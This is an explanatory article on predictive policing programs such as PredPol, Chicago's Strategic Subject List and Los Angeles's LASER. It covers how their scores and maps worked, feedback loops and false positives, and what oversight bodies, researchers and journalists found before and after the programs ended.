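# Why opaque predictive policing programs were discontinued, and what oversight caught them

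## What do these programs do, and what makes them opaque?

Predictive policing uses past data to estimate where crime will occur, or who will commit or suffer it, so that police can act beforehand. It grew out of crime mapping, which most American police agencies were using by the early 2000s to find "hot spots", the small areas where crime concentrates. Around 2008 the Los Angeles police began to explore forecasting. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, paid seven police agencies to develop predictive models, and in 2011 it backed projects in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, according to Jillian Snider's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (R Street Institute, 2026). Police in Australia, the Netherlands, Britain, Germany and Belgium adopted their own programs. Many of these programs have since closed, often after years in which hardly anyone outside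 the police could explain how they worked.

*Predictive Policing* (Perry, McInnis and colleagues, 2013), a RAND Corporation guide for police agencies, sorts the methods into four categories: predicting crimes, predicting offenders, predicting victims, and identifying who committed past crimes. In practice, two kinds of program emerged. Place-based programs forecast that a type of crime is likely in a small area during a set period. Person-based programs score or rank named people by their estimated risk of committing a crime or being a victim of one.

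### From the records to the street

The best-documented place-based system is PredPol, which almost sixty American cities used by 2015. A police department supplies the type, place and time of each recorded crime, usually for the past year. The software divides the city into boxes 500 feet (about 150 metres) on a side and calculates a risk for each box with a formula that its designers adapted from the study of earthquake aftershocks:

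risk = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θω·e^(−ω × days since that crime)

Here μ is the box's long-run background rate. Each past crime adds to it, where θ sets the size of this aftershock effect and ω sets how fast it fades. If ω is 0.1 per day, for example, the effect halves about every seven days. A box therefore ranks high because it has always had a lot of recorded crime, has had some very recently, or both.

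*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied a large American jurisdiction where the 24 highest-ranked boxes in each district were mapped for every shift. Officers drove to the boxes between calls and patrolled as they normally would. PredPol advised spending "about 6 minutes per hour" in the boxes. Police call this time the dosage.

Other place-based systems use more than past crime data. Shreveport's also used the number of recent juvenile arrests and the presence of residents on probation or parole. Some European systems instead score places on surroundings such as street lighting, bus stops, bars and fast-food outlets, according to *New Technology, Old Injustice*, a study by Ferris and Lyall (2025) for the civil liberties group Statewatch.

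Person-based prediction follows the same steps, but with people instead of boxes. Staff or software pull each person's arrests, injuries and other police records, give each item a weight, add up the weights, and rank people by their totals. Officers then receive the names at the top. The consequences for the people named vary widely. In late 2013 a Chicago police commander came unannounced to the home of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, to warn him against committing crimes. The commander came because McDaniel was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list". Ferris and Lyall list harsher consequences in Europe, including searches, home raids, exclusion from jobs and deportation.

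Some police forces drew up such lists by hand, with officers adding points on a form or choosing the names themselves. These suspect-targeting programs, which single people out for repeated police attention without a specific new offence, should be considered alongside the software. A logistic regression, the kind of model Shreveport used, is also a points system. It multiplies each factor by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A statistical procedure chose those weights, whereas an officer chose the ones on a hand-scored form. Someone whom police visit repeatedly can't tell which method was used, and has the same need to know what put them on the list.

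Neither family's output settles what an officer should do. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor, called this the "handoff problem" at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025). In her example, an officer concentrates on part of town because he remembers earlier predictions there, although no current prediction covers it. The designers did not intend this use, and testing the software alone would not reveal it.

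### Why outsiders could not check

The simplest obstacle is not knowing that a program exists. Ferris and Lyall found that European police use these systems secretively, which prevents the people affected from challenging them. Even researchers can face limits on what they disclose. Jabri had to promise not to name the jurisdiction to obtain real prediction maps and arrest data. Police can also acknowledge a program but not explain how it works. Chicago's police department would not reveal its model or let people on the list contest the data, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 law review article reposted in 2026.

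Commercial secrecy adds to the opacity when police buy a system. PredPol was unusually open about its method and published its algorithm in a peer-reviewed journal. But the algorithm does not show which boxes officers received on a given day, or whether crime followed. The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, attributed the scarcity of independent reviews to the companies' failure to release their raw data.

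Sometimes no records exist to release. Judging whether predictions helped requires a record of what the system predicted, whether officers went there, and what they did. In a controlled trial in Los Angeles, officers used their in-car computers to log when they entered and left each prediction box. Without such logs, nobody can tell a bad forecast from one that officers ignored. Evaluations are often missing too. Joh pointed out that police generally start using technologies without the kind of cost-benefit analysis that regulators require for a new drug. Baltimore's police have used predictive tools since about 2018, with no independent evaluation beforehand.

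A model can also be opaque because its calculations are too complicated for anyone to interpret, which is what people usually mean by a "black box". Few of these programs were opaque in this way. PredPol's formula fits on one line, and most of the European systems that Ferris and Lyall examined use classic statistical methods and no artificial intelligence. A field experiment in Pittsburgh did use a small neural network to catch temporary flare-ups, but a plain moving average of past crime counts captured more crime on average than the other models. Anyone with the inputs and outputs could have checked most of these systems with ordinary office software, but outsiders had neither.

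### What police records leave out

All of these systems start from police records, which are a poor measure of crime. A crime enters the records when someone reports it or an officer discovers it, and both routes leave large gaps. A federal survey published in 2018 estimated that American victims report 63% of robberies to the police, 38% of simple assaults and only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Which crimes officers discover depends on where they are.

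Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, measured the second gap in Oakland, California. They compared drug arrests in 2010 with estimates of drug use, which they made by applying a national health survey to a synthetic population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records, it flagged those same areas. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, despite similar drug use. They argued that software trained on such data "is predicting future policing, not future crime."

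### The feedback loop

The predictions also change the records. Suppose two districts, East and West, have the same amount of street drug dealing. Police run 100 patrols a week, and each patrol has an even chance of discovering an offence. For historical reasons, East gets 60 patrols and West gets 40, so the week's records show about 30 offences in East and 20 in West. If an analyst divides the next week's patrols in proportion to those records, East will get 60 and West 40 again, and the records will again show about 30 and 20 offences. The gap never closes because nothing in the data could reveal that the districts are alike. If the analyst instead treats East as the hot spot and sends it 80 patrols, the next records will show about 40 offences in East and 10 in West. East's recorded offences will have gone from one and a half times West's to four times West's, with no change in crime.

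In this feedback loop, police attention produces records that make the system recommend more attention to the same place. When Lum and Isaac simulated it in Oakland, adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols, the predicted gap between targeted areas and the rest kept widening. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved mathematically when the loop occurs. It models the process as an urn of red and black balls, with each colour standing for recorded crime in one of two areas. Every day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the area of that colour, puts the ball back, and adds another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. When the two areas have equal crime, the long-run share of red balls is random but on average equals the starting share, so the initial imbalance tends to persist, as in the 60–40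 example. But if an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, every patrol eventually goes to the second.

Residents' reports weaken the effect, because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. In one of Ensign and colleagues' examples from Oakland, the busier of two areas has 56.7% of the drug crime. If only discovered offences count, that area gets all the patrols in the urn model. If reports and discoveries are weighted equally, it gets about 60%, slightly above its true share of crime. That result assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues also proposed discarding a share of discovered crimes equal to the share of the time that patrols visit an area, so that 90% of discoveries are dropped where patrols go 90% of the time. In their simulations, this brought the predictions back to roughly the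 right ratio.

PredPol objected that it used neither drug offences nor arrests, and the makers of a rival product, HunchLab, said that their crime data came from victims' reports. This is a fair reply to the Oakland results, but it does not show that the systems were unbiased. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulates crime in Bogotá, where the share of victims who go to the police ranges from 13% to 33% by district, and trains a PredPol-like model on victims' reports alone. The model predicted only a fifth as many hot spots as there really were in the district with the least reporting, and 26% too many in a district where reporting was common. This error can occur without a feedback loop, and the people it harms include those who get too little policing.

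Evidence from real patrols is thinner and more mixed. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) re-examined the Los Angeles trial, in which officers were randomly given maps drawn by either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst, without knowing which. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Some of the researchers were affiliated with PredPol, but a more serious limit is that the test could not detect any bias the algorithm's maps shared with the analysts'. Jabri compared boxes that officers saw with similar boxes that they did not see. Patrols reduced serious crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, which should lower a box's later score. Recorded traffic incidents also appeared to rise, which would raise the score in any system that counted them. Whether the loop raises or lowers a box's score therefore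 depends on which crimes the formula counts. Jabri also found that the patrols widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious violent crime and in traffic incidents.

In the most recent study, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot policing by simulating 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. They found feedback loops in both. PredPol's algorithm was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster. Its patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but in most runs they shifted towards white neighbourhoods when it used all recorded crime. Because the simulation treats police records as complete and ignores deterrence, it is better evidence that the feedback loop can run in either direction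 than of what happened in Baltimore.

A runaway feedback loop seems to be a serious danger where officers find the offences themselves, as with drugs or stop and search, and a milder one for burglary and car theft. Lists of people can also carry the more serious danger. If a score counts stops or arrests, a listed person attracts more of them, and each one helps keep that person on the list.

### Why most people on a list are false positives

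Person-based prediction has a further problem that even perfect records would not fix. Serious violence is rare, and a prediction that a particular person will be involved in it is usually wrong. Suppose that a police force scores 100,000 people, of whom 200 will be involved in a shooting in the next year. Suppose its model is better than one could reasonably hope for, flagging 80% of those 200 and wrongly flagging only 5% of everyone else. The resulting list would contain 160 people who will be involved in a shooting and 4,990 who will not, so about 97% of the names would be false positives. Cutting the rate of wrongful flags from 5% to 1% would still leave 998 false positives, or 86% of the list.

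A person on the longer version of such a list has a 3% chance of involvement, about fifteen times the average. That might justify offering them a job or a social worker, but it is a much weaker basis for stopping them repeatedly. The mistakes are also hard for people running the program to see, because when a listed person stays out of trouble, police can attribute that to the warning visit.

### Detection, confirmation and discontinuation

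Three events in the life of a failed program are easy to run together, and they can fall years apart.

Detection means the first time someone outside the program's staff learned of a specific failure and documented it, although in a few cases the police found the failure first through their own tests. McDaniel learned of the heat list when the commander came to his door, but this does not count as detection because the visit did not establish how well the list predicted anything. Lum and Isaac's paper does not count either. They had no PredPol forecasts to examine, so they showed that the method could fail, not that a working program had failed.

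Official confirmation comes when the police or a body with authority over them acknowledges the failure on the record. That body may be a court, a privacy regulator or an inspector general (an official with legal power to examine and report on a public body's records). The delay between detection and confirmation shows how long critics had evidence but lacked the standing to get the failure officially acknowledged.

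Discontinuation is the official end of a named program. Its data, staff or methods may stay in use under another name. A program can also end before anyone confirms a problem with it, or for an unrelated reason such as a budget cut, so an end date alone is weak evidence that oversight worked.

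## What did Chicago's inspector general find in the list of people at risk of shootings?

The "heat list" that led a police commander to visit Robert McDaniel's home in 2013 was the first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List. The Chicago police used the list and its successor, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, from 2012 to 2019. The city's inspector general examined both and published the results in January 2020, twelve weeks after the police ended the program.

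### How the scores worked

A research team at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the model, and the police received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The first five were called the Strategic Subject List, and the sixth, launched on 9 January 2019, was called the Crime and Victimization Risk Model. The police sent the team records without names, and the team calculated scores, which the police then matched to individuals.

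Each score was meant to reflect a person's chance of becoming a "party to violence", either the victim or the offender in a shooting, over the next 18 months. Version 5 gave people a score from 0 to 500 based on eight inputs:

- times the person was a shooting victim
- times the person was a victim of aggravated battery or assault
- age at latest arrest
- arrests for violent offences
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
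- arrests for drug offences
- the trend in the person's involvement in crime
- gang affiliation

Version 6 dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation and sorted people into risk tiers. A high score did not show whether a person was likely to shoot someone or to be shot.

The model scored everyone the police had arrested in the four years before a calculation, even for a non-violent misdemeanour, but not gunshot victims whom the police had never arrested. It could not link these victims' records because the police assign an identification number to each person they arrest and fingerprint, but not to victims. This was a large gap in a system for finding future victims, since 85 of Chicago's 405 homicide victims (21%) in the year from March 2013 had no criminal record.

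### What RAND found in the first version

Version 1 used a different method, based on research showing that people arrested alongside future homicide victims had a higher risk of being killed themselves. For each person with an arrest record, it counted "first-degree" links, meaning people arrested with them who later became homicide victims, and "second-degree" links, which connected them to a victim through one other person. It counted links over five years and gave recent ones more weight. Each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before, and for some people the estimate was thousands of times the general public's risk. The builders did not trust such high figures, so they capped the score at "500+".

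In March 2013 the police turned these scores into a list of 426 people. They had planned to list the top 20 in each district and everyone scoring 500 or more, but staff also used their own judgement and left some high scorers off. These omissions made an evaluation possible. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot for RAND with federal funding. The police would not assign people to the list at random, so the researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 unlisted people with at least one link to a homicide victim. They estimated each person's chance of being listed from their age, arrests, police contacts, links and risk score, and gave the most weight to those who most resembled the people on the list. The weighted group carried about as much statistical information as a sample of 273 people. Its risk scores were still somewhat lower than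 the listed group's, and the researchers adjusted for that.

Over the following year, listed people were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, beyond what chance could explain. They were about 50% more likely to have at least one "contact card", a police record of an encounter, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

That last figure rests on only nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group, and the other four outcomes showed no significant difference. It also doesn't mean that the list led people to commit shootings. Saunders and colleagues had dates for only five of the nine shootings, and one of the five took place before the list existed. The police offered a simpler explanation, that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. The list may therefore have helped solve some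 shootings, but there is no sign that it prevented any.

The citywide figures were no better evidence that the list reduced homicides. Chicago had about 3.9 fewer homicides a month after the list appeared, but homicides were already falling. When the researchers repeated the calculation with false start dates in each of the six months before, they found a larger drop every time.

The list also included only three of the 405 people killed that year. Those three were 0.7% of the people on the list, while 0.4% of the 17,754 people with links who were left off were killed. Most of the model's predictive value seems to have come from whether a person had any link at all, and ranking people by their number of links seems to have added little, although three deaths are too few to be sure.

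The study could not determine whether the idea was bad or the police had hardly tried it. Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. The researchers watched 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings, and more than two-thirds of them did not mention the list. Hollywood told a reporter that the program "just got lost" among other anti-crime initiatives (Morris, 2016, *Predictive Policing Did Nothing to Prevent Violence in Chicago*).

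### Why the evaluation was out of date on arrival

The RAND study appeared on 12 August 2016. Five days later, the Chicago Police Department replied in a press release, *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). The department accepted that the study had found no benefit from the program's first months, but called the findings "outdated". It was by then using Version 5, which it described as more than three times as accurate, and was developing Version 6. It also pointed out, correctly, that RAND had studied the effects of using the list, not the model's accuracy.

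The reply had some merit, because Version 5 relied on people's own arrests and injuries instead of their links to homicide victims. But a new model needs its own test. Although RAND had a contract to evaluate Versions 1, 5 and 6, the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that neither RAND nor the police had evaluated Versions 2 through 5. The "repeated quantitative evaluations" mentioned in the press release may have been the builders' own tests. In one of these, the Illinois Institute of Technology reported that 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people were involved in gun violence within 18 months.

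Outside evaluators could hardly have kept up with changes to the model. The police introduced a new version about once a year, but each prediction covered 18 months and a study took longer than that. RAND's was published almost three and a half years after the list was created. Any unfavourable result would therefore concern a version that the police had already replaced. Evaluators could have avoided the wait by using each new version to predict a past period from the data available before it, but they would have needed access to the model.

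Later work suggests that such a test might have gone fairly well. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues trained a new model on Chicago police records of almost 644,000 people. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, almost 13% were shot within 18 months. That is a very high rate for such a rare event, although about 87% were false positives.

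### What the newspapers obtained

The public first saw the data in May 2017, after a legal battle between the police and the *Chicago Sun-Times*, according to *Police Assign 'Heat Score' To 398,000 People To Track Violence* (Ali, 2017). The police superintendent had said about 1,400 people were driving the city's gun violence, but the file contained scores for 398,684 unnamed people.

Posadas (2017) analysed the file in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* for Upturn, a research group that studies technology and justice. A police spokesman had said that only people with scores of 250 or above came to the department's attention. Posadas counted 287,404 people above 250, or 72% of the file. She also found that age accounted for about 89% of the variation in scores, so the project, which had cost millions of dollars, was mostly ranking people by how young they were.

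She was probably wrong to count 133,474 people as never arrested, because the inspector general later established that people were put in the file because of an arrest. The released inputs counted only arrests for violence, drugs and weapons, so these people had probably been arrested for something else. An outside analyst could not easily have known this without documentation from the police.

The police did not release the formula, and in June 2017 the *Sun-Times* and three journalists sued for it, as Nonprofit Quarterly reported. Even the formula would not have shown whether the scores were current or how officers used them. For example, the police had not updated the scores for ten months, although Posadas wrote that they recalculated them every day.

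### What the inspector general found inside the department

The inspector general's staff had access to records that reporters did not. They examined the police's internal dashboards, arrest reports, training material and grant documents, and emails from the superintendent's office to the mayor's. They also interviewed police, RAND researchers, sheriff's staff and Miles Wernick of the Illinois Institute of Technology. They reviewed Version 5, which had scored 399,412 people by July 2018, and Version 6, which had scored 313,513 by March 2019.

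The inspector general's most damaging finding was that the police had not updated the scores between August 2016, the same month they dismissed RAND's findings as outdated, and the arrival of Version 6 in January 2019. For nearly two and a half years, the scores officers saw on the dashboard did not reflect anything that had happened since the last update. Staying out of trouble did not change a person's score, and anyone first arrested in 2017 had none. The scores were supposed to cover 18 months, a period that ended in early 2018.

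The underlying records also contained errors. Some people had no age listed for their latest arrest, even though age strongly influenced the score. Others had criminal activity recorded after their deaths, or more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten. The Chicago Office of Inspector General said these problems affected only a small percentage of people.

Many of the people using the scores did not understand them. The only training material for commanders dated from Version 3 and listed co-arrests as an input, although Version 5 no longer used them. Two commanders did not know of any formal training. One district commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said that all of them were gang members. In the data, 16.3% were confirmed gang members. Officers who believed the higher figures would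 have taken having a score as a sign of gang membership, when it only meant that the police had arrested the person at some point.

The police had also lost track of who could see the scores. Every sworn officer had access, whatever their duties, and nobody monitored what they did with it. Senior technical staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access to the scores. This was wrong:

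- The Cook County sheriff's office had been entitled to the scores since July 2015 under a written agreement.
- The mayor's office received emails about shootings that sometimes mentioned whether the victim or offender had a score.
- Prosecutors sometimes received records that included defendants' scores.

From March 2015, scores also appeared in the written narratives of arrest reports, so any agency that received those reports could see the scores. According to Posadas, the police department had directed officers to leave scores out of such reports.

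Staff disagreed about what the scores were for. Several senior officers said the scores were only for selecting people for "custom notifications", the warning visits that McDaniel and others received, which were also supposed to offer social services. But written orders also mentioned the scores in connection with an anti-gang strategy and a program for prosecuting repeat offenders more severely.

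These uses meant that an arrest could have serious consequences even without a conviction. Suppose officers arrested a man for assault and prosecutors then dropped the charge. The arrest still counted towards his score, which could lead to a warning visit. After that visit, under a police directive quoted in View from the Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook*, officers would pursue the highest possible charges if they arrested him again. The inspector general concluded that the program may have "effectively punished individuals for criminal acts for which they had not been convicted", and recommended treating arrests that end in conviction differently from those that do not. The office took no position on whether an arrest alone helps to predict violence.

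*Patrolling the Future* (2020), a student thesis at Duke University, provides a little evidence that the distinction mattered in court. It compared people eligible for the pilot list with similar people who were not. Those eligible were 2.07 times as likely to be found not guilty of all charges. The difference came mainly from people with earlier drug arrests, and one possible reason is that the police arrested them on weaker evidence. The thesis covers only the pilot.

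The inspector general called the scores "unreliable", which a footnote defines as not an adequate basis for operational use. The inspector general's staff did not test the predictions by checking how many people with high scores were later involved in shootings. The advisory is therefore strong evidence of bad management, but it provides little evidence about how well Version 5 or 6 could predict when its data were fresh.

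### Why the program closed

In August 2019, the police told the inspector general, but apparently not the public, that they intended to end the program. The federal grant period, already extended by a year, ended on 30 September, and the program closed on 1 November. The inspector general published the advisory on 23 January 2020, and a police spokesman confirmed the closure to reporters that day.

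The advisory therefore can't have caused the closure, but the review behind it might have contributed. The review appears to have begun in 2018, based on its file number, 18-0106, and the inspector general's staff were talking to the sheriff's office by April 2019. A department under review has a reason to drop a weak program before the results come out, but neither the police nor the inspector general gave this as the reason for the closure. The advisory could still influence the clean-up. It recommended that the police delete the scores from their databases, remove them from written orders, tell commanders that the program was over, and make sure that outside agencies had lost access.

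A police spokesman said the department decided to end the program after RAND reviewed it in 2019, according to the Associated Press' *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*. The review concluded that the model might be able to identify people at higher risk of being shot, but that its scores went out of date quickly and took a lot of time to update. RAND published its report (Agniel, Woods and colleagues, 2019) in *Real-Time Crime Centers in Chicago* on 3 December, a month after the program ended, although the police could have learned of the findings earlier.

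Hollywood, who worked on both RAND studies, later gave a different order of events. In the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the record of a workshop session, he said that the police never validated the models or used them in their operations. According to his slides for the session, the police stopped work on the second model and had RAND evaluate their real-time crime centres instead. If so, the police had largely given up on the model before RAND finished its review. The 2016 study is even less likely to have ended the program, since the police dismissed it as irrelevant and kept the program going for three more years.

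Others credit public pressure. At the same workshop, the law professor Andrew Ferguson (not the inspector general at the time, Joseph Ferguson) said community organizing had played an essential role. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, pointed to "years of public criticism" and said the police should never have used the models. Pressure from the press forced the release of the data and probably made the program harder to defend. But the program continued for more than two years after the 2017 revelations, and the police launched a new version during that time.

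The end of the grant best fits the timing of the closure. As late as January 2019, the police had no plan for running the model once the federal money and the partnership with the Illinois Institute of Technology ended. The institute had not given them the algorithm by August 2019, and on 21 November, three weeks after the closure, the police told the inspector general that they expected to receive it the following week.

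Still, losing a grant does not force a department with more than 12,000 officers to abandon a tool it values, and Chicago continued to invest in its real-time crime centres. Most likely, the program ended when it did because the grant ran out, and the police did not fund it themselves because they had never found a use for the scores that seemed worth the money. With another extension of the grant, the program might well have continued, despite what RAND and the newspapers had already published about it.

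## What did Los Angeles's inspector general find in the police lists and crime maps?

In March 2019, Los Angeles's inspector general, Mark Smith, reported on two programs that officers were still using, whereas Chicago's inspector general reported on a program that the police had already closed. The Los Angeles programs were PredPol and Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration), which combined a list of people with a map of gun crime. The police had suspended the list seven months before the report. Smith worked for the Police Commission, a civilian board that oversees the department.

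### Twelve names in every area

The police launched LASER in September 2011 in Newton, one of the city's 21 police areas, and had extended it to 16 areas by 2018. They paid for it mainly with two federal grants worth about $900,000, almost half of which went to Justice & Security Strategies, a research firm that helped design it. The designers compared the program to laser surgery, and the people on its list, called "Chronic Offenders", to tumours that a doctor removes with little harm to the tissue around them.

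According to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), analysts in each area were supposed to read new arrest reports and the cards that officers fill in after questioning someone every day. When a report involved violence or a gun, the analyst could look up the person's history with software from Palantir, a data-analysis company, that combines many police databases on one screen. The analyst, not the software, added up the points, and the 12 people with the highest totals went on the area's list.

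The police changed two of the five scoring rules in 2017. The last two columns of this table apply the old and new rules to a hypothetical man. He is on probation, and the police record him as a gang member. In the past two years, officers have arrested him twice for robbery, one involving a handgun, and have had three other "quality" contacts with him.

| Item | Original rule | Rule from 2017 | His original score | His score from 2017 |
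|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 points | 5 points | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 points | 5 points | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 points for any past handgun arrest | 5 points per gun incident in the past two years | 5 | 5 |
| Violent crime | 5 points for any on record | 5 points per arrest in the past two years | 5 | 10 |
| "Quality" police contacts in the past two years | 1 point each | 1 point each | 3 | 3 |
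| Total | | | 23 | 28 |

The new rules gave more points for recent arrests and fewer for old ones. If both robberies had happened five years ago, the man would still have scored 23 under the original rules, but only 13 under the new ones. Under either version, police contacts could give someone a high score without any arrests for violence. Another man with the same gang and probation records, no arrests for violence or guns, and 18 quality contacts would also score 28.

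Much therefore depended on the meaning of "quality contact," which the written rules did not define. Police staff told the inspector general that it meant a card describing an incident with a gun. The rules also did not specify which crimes were violent, whether possessing a gun counted as using one, or how to treat an arrest that never led to a conviction.

The rules also set no minimum score. Police in every area had to identify at least 12 people for the list, however little violence the area had, so whether someone was included depended partly on who else the police knew there.

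Analysts then made a bulletin for each person, with a photograph, address, vehicles and arrest history. The Appeal's *The LAPD Has a New Surveillance Formula, Powered by Palantir* reported that, according to the department, the software cut this work from an hour to about five minutes. The approved template stated that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop or an arrest. But the area's commander assigned officers to follow up with a letter, a check for warrants, a probation check or a visit to the person's home. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who did fieldwork with the department in 2015, told The Appeal that officers described the task as "Go talk to them, and you might catch them doing something."

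Getting off the list was difficult for the same reason. Brayne said the police could remove someone after two years without police contact. Dennis Kato, a deputy chief, confirmed to The Intercept (2018) that people left the list by not getting stopped, and conceded, "I don't think it's an ideal system." The police did not tell people when they removed them.

The other half of LASER concerned places. Analysts mapped past gun crime and drew boxes around the densest clusters, and commanders could approve, change or reject the boxes. These LASER zones stayed in place for at least nine months, and there were 40 by December 2018. Officers were supposed to spend their spare time on duty in the zones and to identify "anchor points" connected with the crime there, such as a liquor store or a park.

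### How campaigners obtained a review

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group founded in 2011, began requesting records about LASER in 2017. The police largely ignored the requests, according to *LAPD not giving up on data-driven policing*, a CBS News report, and the coalition sued in early 2018. The lawsuit led to the release of the October 2017 checklist, with its new scoring rules and minimum of 12 names.

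In May 2018, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition used these records in its report *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, along with focus groups and a survey of 300 residents. In the survey, 76% of respondents said the police never stopped them, and 2%, only about six people, reported 11 or more stops a week. The checklist was much better evidence than the survey because it was the department's own document and showed that the program required names whether or not an area had enough violent offenders to fill a list.

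The coalition, the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California, the inspector general's office and the police gave presentations at a special Police Commission hearing on 24 July 2018. On 14 August the commissioners voted unanimously for an audit. Courthouse News reported that one of them, Cynthia McClain-Hill, also won approval for a separate review of the bulletins and said she was inclined to end them. CNN (2019) attributed the audit to a community backlash.

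That same month the police stopped using the list and its database, before the inspector general had analysed either. The police chief, Michel Moore, later said that the list had "too many inconsistencies" and that continuing despite so much criticism would have damaged public trust, according to MyNewsLA. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019) noted that the public did not learn of the suspension until March 2019. During those seven months, campaigners were still demanding an end to the list.

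### What the files showed

Smith's staff asked the police for every document on the programs and received only two that explained how to run the list. They found no formal orders or manual. They visited eight areas that had used LASER for more than two years and analysed the whole database. They also examined 101 files, choosing the two highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring active people in each area that had enough active people. This sample was useful for finding errors but not for estimating how common they were. Their stated methods did not include interviews with people on the list.

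The areas visited were running quite different programs under the same name. Five of the eight chose people based on officers' informal recommendations, and two did not use the points at all. Three areas listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. Two areas did nothing further about the people they listed, while another told patrol officers to try to contact those on its list every day.

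The database listed 637 people, 234 of them marked as active. Staff recorded this status with a tick box and no dates, so nobody could tell how long a person had been on the list. The total was also uncertain, because the database dated only from 2017 and lacked some earlier records, and the coalition's report counted more than 800 bulletins.

Of the 637 people, 112 had zero points, apparently because some areas had chosen people without scoring them. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition later wrote in *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* that a fifth of the people labelled Chronic Offenders had no earlier arrests or police contact, but the zero scores do not establish that.

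Only 255 people had a detailed breakdown of their points. Of these, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime, including 34 people with none, and about half had no gun-related arrest. Smith's staff calculated the arrest counts by dividing each person's points by five. Under the 2017 rules, points covered only the past two years, so some of these people may have had longer records of violence. Even so, these figures are not evidence that the police were consistently finding the city's most violent people.

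The inspector general checked 101 files more closely and found people who were already in custody, people with only non-violent arrests, and scores that were too high or too low. The police could not supply bulletins for 42 of the 101. The Newton division, where LASER began, provided four bulletins in total and said it had never given them to officers.

Some of the surviving paperwork also weakened the legal safeguards. One area's bulletins told officers to stop the person named, and later versions told them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". Officers are supposed to have grounds for suspicion before deciding to stop someone, so this instruction reversed the order. Only nine of the 16 areas that submitted bulletins used the approved format, which included a legal warning.

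The coalition exposed LASER's rules more than six and a half years after the program began. Finding that many areas did not follow those rules took another ten months and required access to the police's own database.

### Was the list racially biased?

The database had no field for race, so the police could not have monitored the list for bias without looking up each person. Smith's staff looked up the 233 active people (one of the 234 entries was a duplicate) and compared them with about 83,000 arrests for serious violent crime from 2012 to 2018.

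| Group | Active people on the list | Arrests for serious violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Latino | 53% | 49% |
| Black | 31% | 34% |
| White | 15% | 12% |

The match was evidence in the police's favour, because Black residents' share of the list should have been higher than 34% if analysts had been using it to single them out beyond what violent-crime arrests would predict.

Critics rejected the comparison because arrests also reflect police decisions. If officers arrest Black suspects more readily than white suspects for the same assault, both columns will contain the same excess and still match. The coalition also argued that gang records and parole status stand in for race. Police contacts could add points to a score, and the coalition's report found that 33% of the 484,000 pedestrians officers stopped between July 2012 and June 2014 were Black. Black people make up about 8% of the city's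 residents, according to FOX 11's *Racial disparities in LAPD arrest data noted in LA city controller report*, which also included the department's reply that population is the wrong benchmark for arrests.

Arrests for serious violence are a better basis for comparison than drug arrests, since victims often report robberies and assaults. But the comparison treats everyone on the list as having been arrested for serious violence, and many had not been. It also leaves out the 403 inactive people. In a later essay, the coalition wrote that nearly half of everyone targeted was Black, though this may refer to a larger group than the 233. The audit therefore shows that the active list was about as racially uneven as violent-crime arrests, but it doesn't show how much of that unevenness came from policing.

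### How much did the list affect people?

Smith's office concluded that the list's direct effect on most people seemed limited. Almost 30% of those in the database had no recorded follow-up, and another 18% had a single entry. Staff classified all 2,250 entries and found that 34% described arrests and 14% described stops, but in most cases they could not tell whether LASER had led to them or an analyst had just noted them. Another 20% recorded attempts to check on or contact someone, and in about 70% of these the officers could not find the person.

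Even the 14 people with the most entries had only 12 face-to-face contacts in total that clearly resulted from the LASER program. Across the whole database, staff found one complaint that appeared to arise from being listed and one use of force, below the most serious category, that appeared connected with the program.

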